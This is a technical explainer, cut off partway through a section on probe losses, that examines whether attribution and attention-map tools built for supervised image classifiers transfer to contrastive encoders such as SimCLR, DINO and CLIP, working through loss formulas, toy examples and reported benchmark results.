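# Do interpretability tools built for supervised image classifiers work on contrastive encoders?

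## What is a contrastive encoder, and what do tools for classifiers assume?

A contrastive encoder is a neural network trained without labels to turn an image into a vector, for example a list of 2,048 numbers. During training, the network receives two altered copies of each photograph, and an optimiser adjusts its weights so that the two copies get similar vectors while other photographs get different ones. Engineers then use the network as the first stage of systems that classify, search or segment images.

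Interpretability tools for vision networks were mostly developed for supervised image classifiers, which have one output for each class. A tool might draw a heat map of the pixels that raised the score for "zebra", or list the training photographs that pushed that score up. An encoder has no class scores to explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that most explanation methods need labels to select which part of the output to explain, and that the coordinates of an encoder's vector correspond to no quantity a user knows.

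### How a classifier arrives at a class score

Take a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. Its layers reduce an image to a vector $h$ of 2,048 numbers. In a classifier one further layer follows, which holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class $c$ and computes

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c .$$

The number $s_c$ is the class score. A network for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, has 1,000 such scores. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, $p_c = \exp(s_c) / \sum_k \exp(s_k)$. The training loss for an image with label $y$ is $-\log p_y$, which is small when the correct class has a high probability.

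In a supervised classifier, labels fix the meaning of each output. The "zebra" score refers to zebras in every image because training raised it on photographs people labelled as zebras and lowered it on the rest. For given weights, the loss on each photograph depends only on that photograph and its label.

Removing the last layer leaves a network that maps images to $h$, so every classifier of this type contains an encoder. A ResNet-50 encoder trained contrastively has the same layers as the encoder in a ResNet-50 classifier and differs only in its weights. Most tools use gradients and activations, which are available in both.

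### One training step of SimCLR

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a simple contrastive method. In each training step, the program takes a batch of $N$ unlabelled images and makes two copies of each. It randomly augments each copy by cutting out part of the picture and enlarging it to full size, distorting the colours, and blurring the result. The encoder turns each of the $2N$ copies into an embedding $h$, and a small network called the projection head turns each embedding into a shorter vector, the projection. The program then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of projections, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

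For any one copy, the other copy of the same image is the positive, and the $2(N-1)$ copies of other images are the negatives. The loss is a version of InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018):

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s^{+}/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s_k^{-}/\tau)}$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the similarity to the positive, and $s_k^{-}$ is the similarity to the $k$-th of $K$ negatives. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The program averages the loss over all $2N$ copies and updates the weights of the encoder and the head together.

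A batch of two images gives each copy two negatives. Suppose a copy's similarity is 0.9 to its positive and 0.1 and 0.0 to its negatives, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.8, 0.2 and 0. The exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1.00, which sum to 8.27. The positive's share is 6.05/8.27, or 0.73, and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be $\log 3$, about 1.10.

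If we replace the first negative with a photograph much like the original, with a similarity of 0.8, the loss rises to about 0.69, although the image and its two copies haven't changed. A contrastive loss depends on which other images are in the batch, so we have to choose those images before using a tool that needs "the loss for this image".

He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, describe InfoNCE as the log loss of a softmax classifier with $K+1$ classes. This resembles supervised training, but the "classes" are the copies being compared, and the next step uses a new set, so no output has a lasting label. The axes of the projection have no fixed meaning either, because rotating all the projections together leaves their cosine similarities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The axes of the embedding are somewhat less arbitrary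 in a ResNet, whose last units output only zero or positive values, but training doesn't attach words to them either.

Engineers discard the projection head after training. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues added rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees to the augmentations, then trained small networks to predict an image's rotation from either its embedding or its projection. The predictions were right 67.6% of the time from the embedding but 25.6% from the projection, where guessing gives 25%. The head had removed almost all information about rotation, which the loss penalises, while the embedding still carried a good deal. An explanation of the pre-training loss therefore covers a head that will not be used, and information that seems absent from the projection may be present in the embedding.

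According to Chen and colleagues, SimCLR differs from standard supervised learning on ImageNet only in the choice of augmentations, the head and the loss. A SimCLR encoder and a supervised ResNet-50 are therefore a fairly clean pair for comparing how tools perform.

### Other ways of pre-training without labels

The related methods also start from augmented copies of one image. They differ mainly in how they prevent collapse, in which a network makes all copies agree by outputting the same vector for every image. MoCo, by He and colleagues, takes its negatives from a queue of recent batches and encodes them with a slowly moving average of the encoder, which keeps them comparable. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which has no negatives. One network learns to predict the projection that a slowly averaged copy of it computes for the other augmented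 view. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) correlates each coordinate of one copy's projection with each coordinate of the other's across the batch, and pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity, so that matching coordinates agree and different coordinates are uncorrelated. (The paper uses "embedding" for the head's output and "representation" for the encoder's, which can confuse readers used to other papers.) *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains a student network to match the softmax outputs of a slowly averaged teacher. These outputs look like a classifier's but don't correspond to named classes. DINO avoids collapse by centring and sharpening the teacher's outputs.

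*On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Garrido, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives some justification for treating methods with and without negatives as one family. It puts the projections of a batch in a matrix with a column for each image and a row for each coordinate. Contrastive methods penalise overlap between columns, while Barlow Twins penalises overlap between rows. The paper proves that the two penalties differ only by terms that depend on the lengths of the rows and columns, so the difference is constant if all these lengths are fixed. In practice, most methods fix only the row lengths or only the column lengths. SimCLR fits the theorem if its similarities are replaced by their absolute values, which barely changed the accuracy of a linear probe (68.71% against 68.61%). BYOL and DINO do not fit it fully. Because the theorem is about losses,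 it makes it plausible, but does not prove, that a tool behaves similarly on SimCLR and Barlow Twins.

All of these encoders contain a lot of class information. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained with labels on a frozen encoder's embeddings. For ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet, Zbontar and colleagues list linear-probe accuracies of 69.3% for SimCLR, 73.2% for Barlow Twins and 74.3% for BYOL, against 76.5% for the supervised network. However, Kaiming He and colleagues found that their probe trained best at a learning rate of 30, and inferred that feature magnitudes can differ substantially from those of a supervised network. That difference alone could make a tool unreliable if it uses a fixed activation threshold set on a classifier.

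*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) combined DINO's loss with a masked-patch objective from an earlier method, iBOT. In this objective, the student receives an image with some patches hidden and has to match the teacher's outputs at the hidden positions. Results on DINOv2 therefore do not isolate the effect of augmentations and need separate handling.

The extra masked-patch objective changes the features. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, trained DINO with and without it at four model sizes, keeping the other settings the same within each size. Adding it improved classification, segmentation and detection at every size. But it made patches harder to match between a crop and the full image in the two smaller models, and in the two larger ones a linear decoder recovered less colour and texture from the last layer. Scale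 also complicates the comparison, because DINOv2 was trained on 142 million curated images. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that DINO was better than DINOv2 at finding the closest match for a corrupted patch. It also reports that iBOT, which uses the masked-patch loss too, did at least as well as DINO, so that loss could not explain DINOv2's weaker result.

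CLIP contrasts images with captions instead of with augmented copies. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training it on 400 million image-text pairs. A user can give CLIP named outputs by embedding the name of each class as text and treating the result as a fixed weight vector for that class, as the overview *Generative Models* (2026) explains. CLIP is therefore a useful comparison but weak evidence about encoders trained without text.

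### What each family of tools takes from a classifier

Attribution maps score each pixel or region by its contribution to one chosen number, the target scalar. Some methods compute the gradient of that number with respect to the pixels; others hide parts of the image and record how the number changes. For a classifier, the target is a class score, usually that of the correct class or the most probable one. Crabbé and van der Schaar see no principled way to pick a coordinate of an embedding to replace the class score, and the available substitutes, such as the similarity to another image, change what the map measures.

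Example-importance methods rank training images by their effect on the model's behaviour. Influence functions, for example, estimate how the loss on a test image would change if a given image were removed from the training set. That loss requires a label. Switching to the unlabelled pre-training loss is usually not enough, because it also depends on parts of the network that engineers discard after pre-training. Crabbé and van der Schaar make this point about an autoencoder's decoder, and it applies equally to the projection head used in contrastive training.

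Attention maps exist only for networks with attention layers, chiefly vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them. The usual map shows how much weight each patch receives from the class token, an extra slot that gathers information from the whole image. A standard supervised transformer computes its class scores from this token, which ties the map to named outputs. DINO has the same token, but Caron and colleagues point out that it is not attached to any label.

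Unit labelling assigns a word to a single unit by comparing the images or regions that activate it with pictures in which people have marked objects, parts and textures. The words come from these annotations, so the procedure needs no class score. A classifier's named outputs can help check the word, because switching off a "wheel" unit should lower the scores for cars and bicycles.

A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activations that represents a property such as "striped". A researcher typically finds it using examples with and without stripes, then measures how much a class score, such as the score for "zebra", rises as the activations move in that direction. Finding the vector requires labelled examples, which an outside dataset can supply, and measuring its effect requires a class score.

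Sparse autoencoders rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which they learn without labels or a classifier. The dependence on a classifier comes later, when researchers test what a direction does by removing it and checking which named outputs change.

### Three questions about transfer

A tool transfers if it is about as faithful and informative on an encoder trained without labels as on a comparable classifier. Asking whether a tool "works" on encoders combines several questions that can have different answers.

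Tools built for classifiers often run on contrastive encoders with little or no change. Most attribution methods need only a number that depends on the pixels, so they can produce a map for one coordinate of an embedding. Attention maps don't need a class output either.

Checking that a map is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes, takes an experiment. One can mask the pixels that the map ranks highest and check that the target scalar changes more than it does after masking random pixels. Looking at the map is not enough. Caron and colleagues show attention maps from DINO that closely follow the outlines of objects, but a neat outline does not establish that the embedding depends on those patches. The less striking map for coordinate 731 might do better in a masking test.

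That map would still not help much in explaining why a network classified a picture as a zebra. We therefore also need to check whether the tool explains the same thing for an encoder as for a classifier, and failures here are easier to miss. In a photograph of a dog on a beach, a map for the class score "dog" should highlight the parts that raise that score. A map for the similarity between two crops of the photograph may also highlight the sand and a parasol, because they too distinguish the photograph from others in the batch. Both maps could be faithful, but it would be a mistake to read the second as an explanation of how the encoder recognises dogs.

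## How can important pixels be found without a class output?

Common attribution methods differ in how they calculate a map, but all of them begin with a target scalar $g(x)$, computed from an image $x$ with pixels $x_1, x_2, \dots$

Saliency maps use the gradient $\partial g/\partial x_i$, which is the rate at which $g$ changes when pixel $i$ changes slightly. Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline $\bar{x}$ that contains little information, such as a black or blurred picture. The program moves from the baseline to the image in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the total change in the pixel:

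$$a_i = (x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x}+\tau(x-\bar{x})\big)\,d\tau .$$

Shapley methods reveal the pixels in many random orders and score each pixel by the average change in $g$ when it appears. Masking methods hide random parts of the image, compute $g$ for each masked copy, and give high scores to the pixels that tend to be visible when $g$ is high. A contrastive encoder has no class score to use as $g$, so the user has to choose how to reduce its hundreds or thousands of outputs to one number.

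The simplest substitute for a class output is a single coordinate of the embedding. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct images. The conditions were favourable because training for the "disentangled" versions encourages each coordinate to track one property, such as the position or size of a shape. They trained 120 of these networks on handwritten digits and 120 on simple shapes. In the networks they examined closely, a coordinate's map could change completely between two similar images, and several coordinates highlighted the same region. Stronger disentanglement training slightly reduced the correlation between coordinates' maps on the digits but increased it on the shapes. Their explanation is that a network can use the edges of a shape to compute both its position and its size, so coordinates with different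 meanings can depend on the same pixels. Contrastive encoders aren't trained to disentangle their coordinates, so their maps are likely to be at least as hard to interpret.

### Similarity to the image's own embedding

Crabbé and van der Schaar's alternative, label-free importance, uses all the coordinates together. They derive it from a classifier. Instead of explaining only the most probable class, we could make a map for every class and add the maps up, weighting each by the probability of its class:

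$$b_i=\sum_j f_j(x)\,a_i(f_j).$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the probability of class $j$, and $a_i(f_j)$ is the score of pixel $i$ when that probability is the target. With 1,000 classes, this would take 1,000 maps. But most attribution methods are linear, meaning the map for a weighted sum of targets equals the weighted sum of their maps. A single map for the combined target therefore gives the same answer.

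The formula still works if $f_j$ is a coordinate of an embedding instead of a probability. The target is then an inner product:

$$g_x(\tilde{x})=\sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j(\tilde{x})=f(x)\cdot f(\tilde{x}).$$

The first factor in the inner product is the embedding of the original image, which stays fixed. The second is the embedding of $\tilde{x}$, the altered image that the attribution method feeds to the encoder. A pixel gets a high score if including it raises the inner product. Implementing this takes a short wrapper around the encoder, and the existing attribution tool runs unchanged.

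As an example, take an image with three pixels and the encoder $f(x)=(2x_1+x_2,\;x_2+x_3)$. At $x=(1,1,1)$ the embedding is $(3,2)$, so the target is

$$3(2\tilde{x}_1+\tilde{x}_2)+2(\tilde{x}_2+\tilde{x}_3)=6\tilde{x}_1+5\tilde{x}_2+2\tilde{x}_3 .$$

With a baseline of zero, the three scores are 6, 5 and 2. They sum to 13, the squared length of the embedding ($3^2+2^2$).

That sum is an instance of a property called completeness. The scores from integrated gradients always add up to $g(x)-g(\bar{x})$, and substituting the inner product gives

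$$\sum_i b_i=\lVert f(x)\rVert^2-f(x)\cdot f(\bar{x}).$$

The last term is zero in the example, but a real encoder usually gives a black or blurred image a non-zero embedding. The scores then divide up the similarity gained over the baseline, and a different baseline changes the total. (The formula for integrated gradients in Crabbé and van der Schaar's appendix starts the path at the image instead of the baseline. This is apparently a misprint, since completeness would fail.)

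Rotating or reflecting all the embeddings together leaves every inner product, and therefore every score, unchanged. Label-free importance scores thus don't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes, unlike single coordinates. Stretching one axis does change the scores, even if a linear probe could undo the stretch by shrinking one of its weights, so two encoders can hold the same information for a probe and still have different importance maps.

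### Testing the maps by masking

To test whether these maps are faithful, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained SimCLR with a ResNet-18 encoder on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The encoder outputs 512 numbers. For each test image they ranked the pixels by label-free importance, replaced the top $M$ pixels with those of a heavily blurred copy, and measured the latent shift, the distance between the old and new embeddings:

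$$\lVert f(x)-f(x_{\text{masked}})\rVert .$$

The latent shift rose steeply as the first few pixels were masked and more slowly after that. For each attribution method, it was well above the shift from masking the same number of random pixels. Integrated gradients gave the largest shifts on SimCLR and on two autoencoders, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on heartbeat recordings.

Apart from the general flaws of masking tests, the win for integrated gradients calls for some caution because the method's baseline was the same blurred image that the test used to replace pixels. A plain gradient uses no baseline. More importantly for the question of transfer, the CIFAR-10 experiment didn't include a supervised ResNet-18. The result is good evidence that the maps beat chance on a contrastive encoder, but it doesn't show whether they are as faithful there as on a classifier.

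In a further check, the top-ranked pixels were removed from the digit dataset and a new autoencoder was trained on what remained. Its loss rose more than when random pixels were removed. Retraining guards against the possibility that masking affects a network only because masked images are unlike its training data, but the paper did not run this check on SimCLR.

In another comparison, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained three autoencoders on handwritten digits, one each to reconstruct, denoise and fill in images, and a classifier with the same encoder layers. Correlations between the label-free maps of different autoencoders ranged from 0.31 to 0.39, and those between an autoencoder's maps and the classifier's ranged from 0.32 to 0.44. Training with labels therefore changed the maps about as much as swapping one unlabelled task for another. These encoders output only four numbers and none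 was contrastive, so I would not expect the figures to carry over to SimCLR, but the design is sensible to repeat.

### What the inner product hides

An inner product depends on both the direction and the length of an embedding. With plain gradients, however, the label-free target captures only changes in length. At the original image, the gradient of $f(x)\cdot f(\tilde{x})$ with respect to $\tilde{x}$ is exactly half the gradient of $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$. A pixel therefore gets a score of zero if a small change to it turns the embedding without changing its length. Integrated gradients and masking make large changes to the image, so they also detect changes in direction, but they still mix the two effects.

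In the three-pixel example, the inner product and cosine similarity rank the second and third pixels differently. Hiding the second pixel changes the embedding from $(3,2)$ to $(2,1)$, which is much shorter but points in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.992 to the original. Hiding the third pixel instead gives $(3,1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.965. The inner product with the original embedding falls by 5 for the second pixel and only 2 for the third, so the second pixel ranks higher by inner product and the third ranks higher by cosine similarity.

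Which order is more useful depends on what the embedding is for. The embedding's length affects the output of a linear probe, but not the results of a search engine that compares images by cosine similarity. SimCLR's loss doesn't depend on the length of the projection head's output, but the length of the encoder's embedding, which is the head's input, can affect the direction of that output. Training with cosine similarity is therefore not enough reason to treat the embedding's length as noise.

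Embedding length also complicates comparisons between encoders. Label-free scores grow with the square of that length, and probe experiments by He and colleagues suggested that feature magnitudes can differ a lot between contrastive and supervised networks. A larger score in one network therefore doesn't mean that the pixel matters more there. Dividing each map by its total puts the scores on a common scale, unless positive and negative scores nearly cancel.

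Crabbé and van der Schaar justify the weighting partly by noting that many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when inactive. The weighting therefore ignores inactive units and emphasises strongly active ones. This argument is weaker for vision transformers, whose embeddings usually have both positive and negative coordinates. A pixel that pushes a negative coordinate further down still gets a positive score, because it moves the embedding towards its final value, so negative values are not a problem in themselves.

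The scores can miss a pixel's effect on a coordinate near zero, which may be small because large effects cancel. Suppose we add a third coordinate, $x_1-x_3$, to the example. At $(1,1,1)$ it equals zero, so it gets no weight and the scores remain 6, 5 and 2. But hiding the third pixel now moves the embedding from $(3,2,0)$ to $(3,1,1)$, a latent shift of about 1.41. Hiding the second pixel produces a shift of the same size, even though the two pixels' scores are 2 and 5. A ReLU unit can cause the same problem, because its output is also zero when one part of the image suppresses what another part would have activated.

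### Random masks and cosine similarity

RELAX, which Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, adapted from a masking method for classifiers called RISE, uses cosine similarity as its target. For $N$ random masks $m_n$ with values between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), the score of pixel $i$ is

$$R_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x),\,f(m_n\odot x)\big)\,m_{n,i},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. The version used in the experiments divides by the total mask weight at pixel $i$ instead of by $N$. The score is then the average similarity over the masked copies in which the pixel is visible. To make a mask, the program switches each cell of a 7-by-7 grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, and shifts it by a random amount.

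Finding important pixels with cosine similarity requires masks or another method that changes the image substantially. An image's similarity to itself is 1, the highest possible value, so the gradient there is zero and a plain saliency map would be blank.

Averaging over random masks also gives a different answer from hiding one pixel at a time. In the original three-pixel example, if we use every possible mask that leaves something visible, the RELAX scores are 0.947, 0.953 and 0.854. The second pixel scores highest by a narrow margin, although hiding only that pixel changes the embedding's direction least. On its own, it produces the embedding $(1,1)$, which points nearly the same way as the full image's embedding, $(3,2)$. The pixel is therefore nearly sufficient for the direction, but hardly necessary when the others are visible. A RELAX map reflects both properties, averaged over the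 masks, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder needs that pixel.

Random masks introduce sampling error. Wickstrøm and colleagues prove that $N\geq\ln(2/\delta)/(2t^2)$ masks are enough to keep the error in a pixel's score below $t$ with probability $1-\delta$. They used 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. By their formula, however, 3,000 masks only guarantee an error below about 0.03 at that probability, and guaranteeing 0.01 would take roughly 26,500. The bound is a worst case, so the real error may well be smaller. It also assumes non-negative embeddings, for which cosine similarity lies between 0 and 1. For embeddings with both signs, the range doubles and the same guarantee takes four times as many masks.

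The RELAX experiments include a supervised encoder for comparison. All three encoders were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet: one with labels, one with SimCLR, and one with SwAV, which trains the encoder to match augmented copies of an image to the same clusters. The table shows pointing game scores, the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring pixel falls on an object that people have marked. VOC and COCO are collections of photographs with marked objects.

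| Dataset and method | Supervised | SimCLR | SwAV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VOC, RELAX | 72.6 | 68.7 | 67.8 |
| VOC, average gradient | 67.1 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| COCO, RELAX | 86.6 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| COCO, average gradient | 82.8 | 75.9 | 76.3 |

RELAX loses 3.9 points on VOC and 1.4 on COCO when SimCLR replaces the supervised encoder, while the average gradient loses about seven points on each dataset. RELAX therefore seems to transfer better, but the two methods also differ in the target they explain. The average gradient is the gradient of the mean of all the embedding's coordinates. That mean depends on the choice of axes, and opposite gradients from different coordinates cancel. A fairer gradient baseline would have used a similarity as its target.

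A high pointing-game score shows that a map matches human judgments of where the object is, not that it is faithful to the encoder. If SimCLR relies more on backgrounds than the classifier does, a faithful map should score lower. Wickstrøm and colleagues also report a faithfulness measure, on which RELAX scored 18.3 for the supervised encoder and 20.2 for SimCLR, compared with 12.8 and 14.8 for the average gradient. But they calculated it with the predictions of AlexNet, a separate classifier, so it tests whether the highlighted pixels affect AlexNet's predictions and provides little evidence about whether they affect the encoder's output.

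Thirteen people also chose the best explanation for each of ten images. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, a variant of it received 29, and the three gradient methods received 21 combined. Some participants said they preferred maps that covered objects to maps that traced edges. These preferences are useful for designing displays, but people can't judge whether a map is faithful to the encoder without seeing what the encoder computes.

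### How certain is it that a pixel matters?

RELAX also produces an uncertainty map, which shows how much the similarity varies among the masked copies that show a given pixel. U-RELAX, the variant in the user study, sets a pixel's score to zero if its uncertainty is above a threshold. Thresholding improved the AlexNet-based measure for the supervised and SimCLR encoders but lowered it for SwAV, from 21.3 to 18.3.

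A pixel's score can vary widely even when the pixel is clearly important, as Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *REPEAT*. For example, if any score above 2 counts as important, we can be confident that pixels scoring 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2 are both important, although the second score varies much more. Their method, REPEAT, runs RELAX ten times with new masks each time. In each run, a pixel counts as important if its score is at least the average for that map. If $p$ is the share of runs in which a pixel counts as important, its uncertainty is $p(1-p)$. This is zero if the pixel is always or never important and highest, at 0.25, if it is important in half the runs.

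The paper's formula differs from this idea because, before calculating the uncertainty, it weights each pass by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in the map. A pixel that passes in all ten runs with half the top score then has $p=0.5$ and gets the maximum uncertainty, even though its result was the same in every run. The effect is small if the important pixels in an image all have similar scores.

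To check REPEAT, the researchers compared a trained network's uncertainty maps with those from the same network with random weights. A sound method should produce more disordered maps for the random network, which gives a positive score. For a ResNet-50 on VOC images, REPEAT scored 0.48 and RELAX −0.08, and for a vision transformer they scored 0.13 and −0.07. RELAX's negative scores suggest that its uncertainty maps are unreliable. Gradient methods adapted with the label-free target did worse than RELAX. However, both networks had supervised ImageNet weights, so the improvement from REPEAT still needs testing on encoders trained without labels.

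### Activation maps and learned masks

RELAX has to run the encoder thousands of times for one image, whereas LaFAM (Karjauv and Albayrak, 2024), a method for convolutional networks, runs it once. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, each a 7 by 7 grid of activations. LaFAM averages the channels at each position, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image.

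For a ResNet, LaFAM has an implicit target scalar, the mean coordinate of the embedding. Each coordinate is the average of one channel over the 49 positions, so before rescaling, the LaFAM map sums to 49 times this mean and shows how much each position contributes to it. Weighting each channel by its coordinate in the embedding would instead break down the embedding's squared length, as label-free importance does. LaFAM therefore depends on the embedding's axes in the same way as the average gradient, although the activations are non-negative and can't cancel.

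Karjauv and Albayrak compared LaFAM with RELAX on ResNet-50 encoders, using 11,294 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. In the pointing game, LaFAM scored 92.1% against 88.3% for RELAX with SimCLR, and 89.9% against 85.5% with SwAV. On 753 VOC images, LaFAM scored 94.7% against 91.6% with SimCLR, and 93.6% against 82.7% with SwAV. LaFAM also beat RELAX on the five other measures. Karjauv and Albayrak gave RELAX 2,048 masks and enlarged its maps in blocks instead of smoothly. They acknowledge that smaller mask cells and more masks could improve RELAX.

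LaFAM did slightly better on SimCLR than on the supervised ResNet-50, where it scored 90.7% on ImageNet and 91.2% on VOC. Grad-CAM, a popular method that weights the channels by their effect on a class score, reached 94.0% and 90.8% on the supervised network. By this standard LaFAM transfers very well. But all but one of the measures compare maps with human outlines of objects, and the remaining score is simply higher for more concentrated maps. None of them measures how the embedding changes when the highlighted region is removed. Each of the 49 activations can also depend on pixels far outside its square, and the rescaling guarantees a bright spot in every image, even when nothing stands out.

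Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NEM-U*, instead train a second network to draw the mask. The encoder stays frozen, and the new network uses activations from several of the encoder's layers to output a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The loss favors masks that keep the image's embedding close to the original embedding in cosine similarity, and it penalizes every pixel left visible. Another term discourages half-transparent masks. Once trained, the network can explain a new image in a single run.

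NEM-U therefore looks for a small set of pixels that can reproduce the embedding's direction. If either of two similar birds in an image is enough to do this, the smallest mask shows only one, whereas RELAX may give both a high score. Møller and colleagues report that NEM-U was faster than earlier methods and gave simpler maps, while overlap with marked objects remained high. They set the balance between similarity and mask size by looking at the resulting masks, which tends to favour settings whose masks look right to people. The mask network might also learn where objects usually are and apply this to new images, so that its masks depend little on the encoder. Measuring the latent shift for each new mask could catch this with little computation.

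One of their examples may help explain the pointing-game results. In a photograph of several animals, the mask for a supervised encoder covered mainly the ears and face of one animal, while the mask for DINO covered all the animals completely. The masks for SwAV and SimCLR included both the animal and the background. If this is typical, some of the drop in RELAX's score from the supervised encoder to SimCLR may come from the encoders using different parts of the image rather than from a fault in the tool, though a single photograph is weak evidence for this.

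### Comparing an image with chosen examples

The methods so far explain why an image's embedding is where it is, without saying compared with what. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, argue that this makes the maps hard to interpret. Some pixels may get high scores only because they make the picture look different from meaningless noise. Their method, COCOA, lets the user choose a set of images $C$, the corpus, and a contrasting set $F$, the foil. The target is

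$$g(\tilde{x})=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos\big(f(\tilde{x}),f(c)\big)-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v\in F}\cos\big(f(\tilde{x}),f(v)\big).$$

A map can show which pixels make an image more similar to a corpus of dog pictures than to a foil of random photographs.

In the three-pixel example, suppose the corpus points along $(1,0)$ and the foil along $(0,1)$, and we use plain inner products for simplicity. The target is then the first coordinate minus the second, or $2x_1-x_3$, and the scores are 2, 0 and −1. The second pixel, which scored 5 before, now scores 0 because it contributes equally to both coordinates. In absolute size it ranks below the third pixel, which counts against the corpus. If we swap corpus and foil but keep the same encoder and image, the scores become −2, 0 and 1, and the third pixel ranks first.

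Lin and colleagues tested the target on a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet, with 100 corpus images per class and 1,500 random foil images. They blurred an image's pixels in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the probability a linear probe gave to the corpus class. A good map makes this probability fall quickly, which gives a low "deletion" score. For the "insertion" score, they started from a blurred image and restored pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. The table shows the averages for images from the corpus class.

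| Target | Integrated gradients: insertion | deletion | Random masks: insertion | deletion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Own embedding | 0.362 | 0.136 | 0.396 | 0.160 |
| Own embedding minus foil | 0.377 | 0.125 | 0.424 | 0.141 |
| Corpus | 0.377 | 0.147 | 0.394 | 0.166 |
| Corpus minus foil (COCOA) | 0.422 | 0.119 | 0.456 | 0.126 |

A random order of pixels scored 0.269 for insertion and 0.268 for deletion. Every target beat this easily, so similarity to an image's own embedding already finds many of the pixels that matter to the probe. With random masks, switching to a corpus brought no improvement until the researchers added a foil. A likely reason is that ResNet embeddings are non-negative and so partly resemble one another whatever the pictures contain, and subtracting the foil removes some of that shared similarity. (All these targets use cosine similarity, so the row for an image's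 own embedding corresponds to RELAX when combined with random masks, but only approximately to Crabbé and van der Schaar's inner product.)

The gap widens when the image and the corpus belong to different classes. For a SimSiam encoder trained on CIFAR-10 without negatives, random masks with the COCOA target gave an insertion score of 0.107, compared with 0.070 for a random order and 0.039 for similarity to the image's own embedding. As we should expect, the pixels that make a dog picture similar to itself are worse than a random choice for finding what makes it resemble a cat. COCOA did not always score highest. With integrated gradients on SimSiam, for images of the same class as the corpus, its insertion score was 0.386, against 0.403 for similarity to the image's own embedding.

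COCOA also outperformed the other targets on a supervised network, a ResNet-18 trained to find abnormalities in X-rays. The data, network size and task all differ from the SimCLR experiment, so the results don't measure how much faithfulness is lost when a network is trained with augmentations instead of labels.

Lin and colleagues also used COCOA to study what SimCLR's representations preserve when an image is augmented. They used the original photograph as the corpus and an altered copy as the image to explain. For a spaniel, the maps highlighted the face after cropping, flipping and colour changes, and the probe still classified the breed correctly. After a 90-degree rotation, which was not among SimCLR's training augmentations, the map highlighted the body and the probe classified the dog as a llama. A few pictures can't establish a rule, but they show how to investigate a mistake using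 a map and a probe together.

The COCOA target has nearly the same form as a class score. If $w$ is the average direction of the corpus embeddings minus the average direction of the foil embeddings, then

$$g(\tilde{x})=w\cdot\frac{f(\tilde{x})}{\lVert f(\tilde{x})\rVert}.$$

COCOA uses a linear classifier whose weights come from averaging examples instead of from training. It needs very few labels. One corpus image could give good results, and using more than about 20 made little difference. With CLIP, a caption can replace the corpus. But whoever chooses the images also decides what the map is labeled as showing, and COCOA will produce a map even if the encoder has learned nothing about them. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend developing a separate check that the embedding contains information about the corpus before interpreting the map.

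## Does adding a classification head make classifier explanations usable?

The usual shortcut for explaining an encoder is to train a probe on the frozen encoder and explain the probe's class score instead of a label-free target. Tools built for classifiers then run unchanged, because the encoder and probe together have the same form as a supervised network.

*How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss used to train a linear probe can change the explanation maps a great deal, even though the encoder stays the same. For a ResNet-50 and 1,000 classes, the probe has only about two million weights, or 8% of the total.

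### Five encoders and two losses

Gairola and colleagues compared a supervised encoder with encoders trained by MoCo v2 (a later version of MoCo), BYOL, DINO and CLIP. They trained probes on each with two different losses. One was cross-entropy, the standard classifier loss $-\log p_y$. The other was binary cross-entropy, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\ell_{\text{BCE}}=-\log\sigma(s_y)-\sum_{c\neq y}\log\big(1-\sigma(s_c)\big),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} .$$

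The first term is small when the correct class has a high score. Each of the other terms is small when one wrong class has a low score, whatever the remaining scores are.

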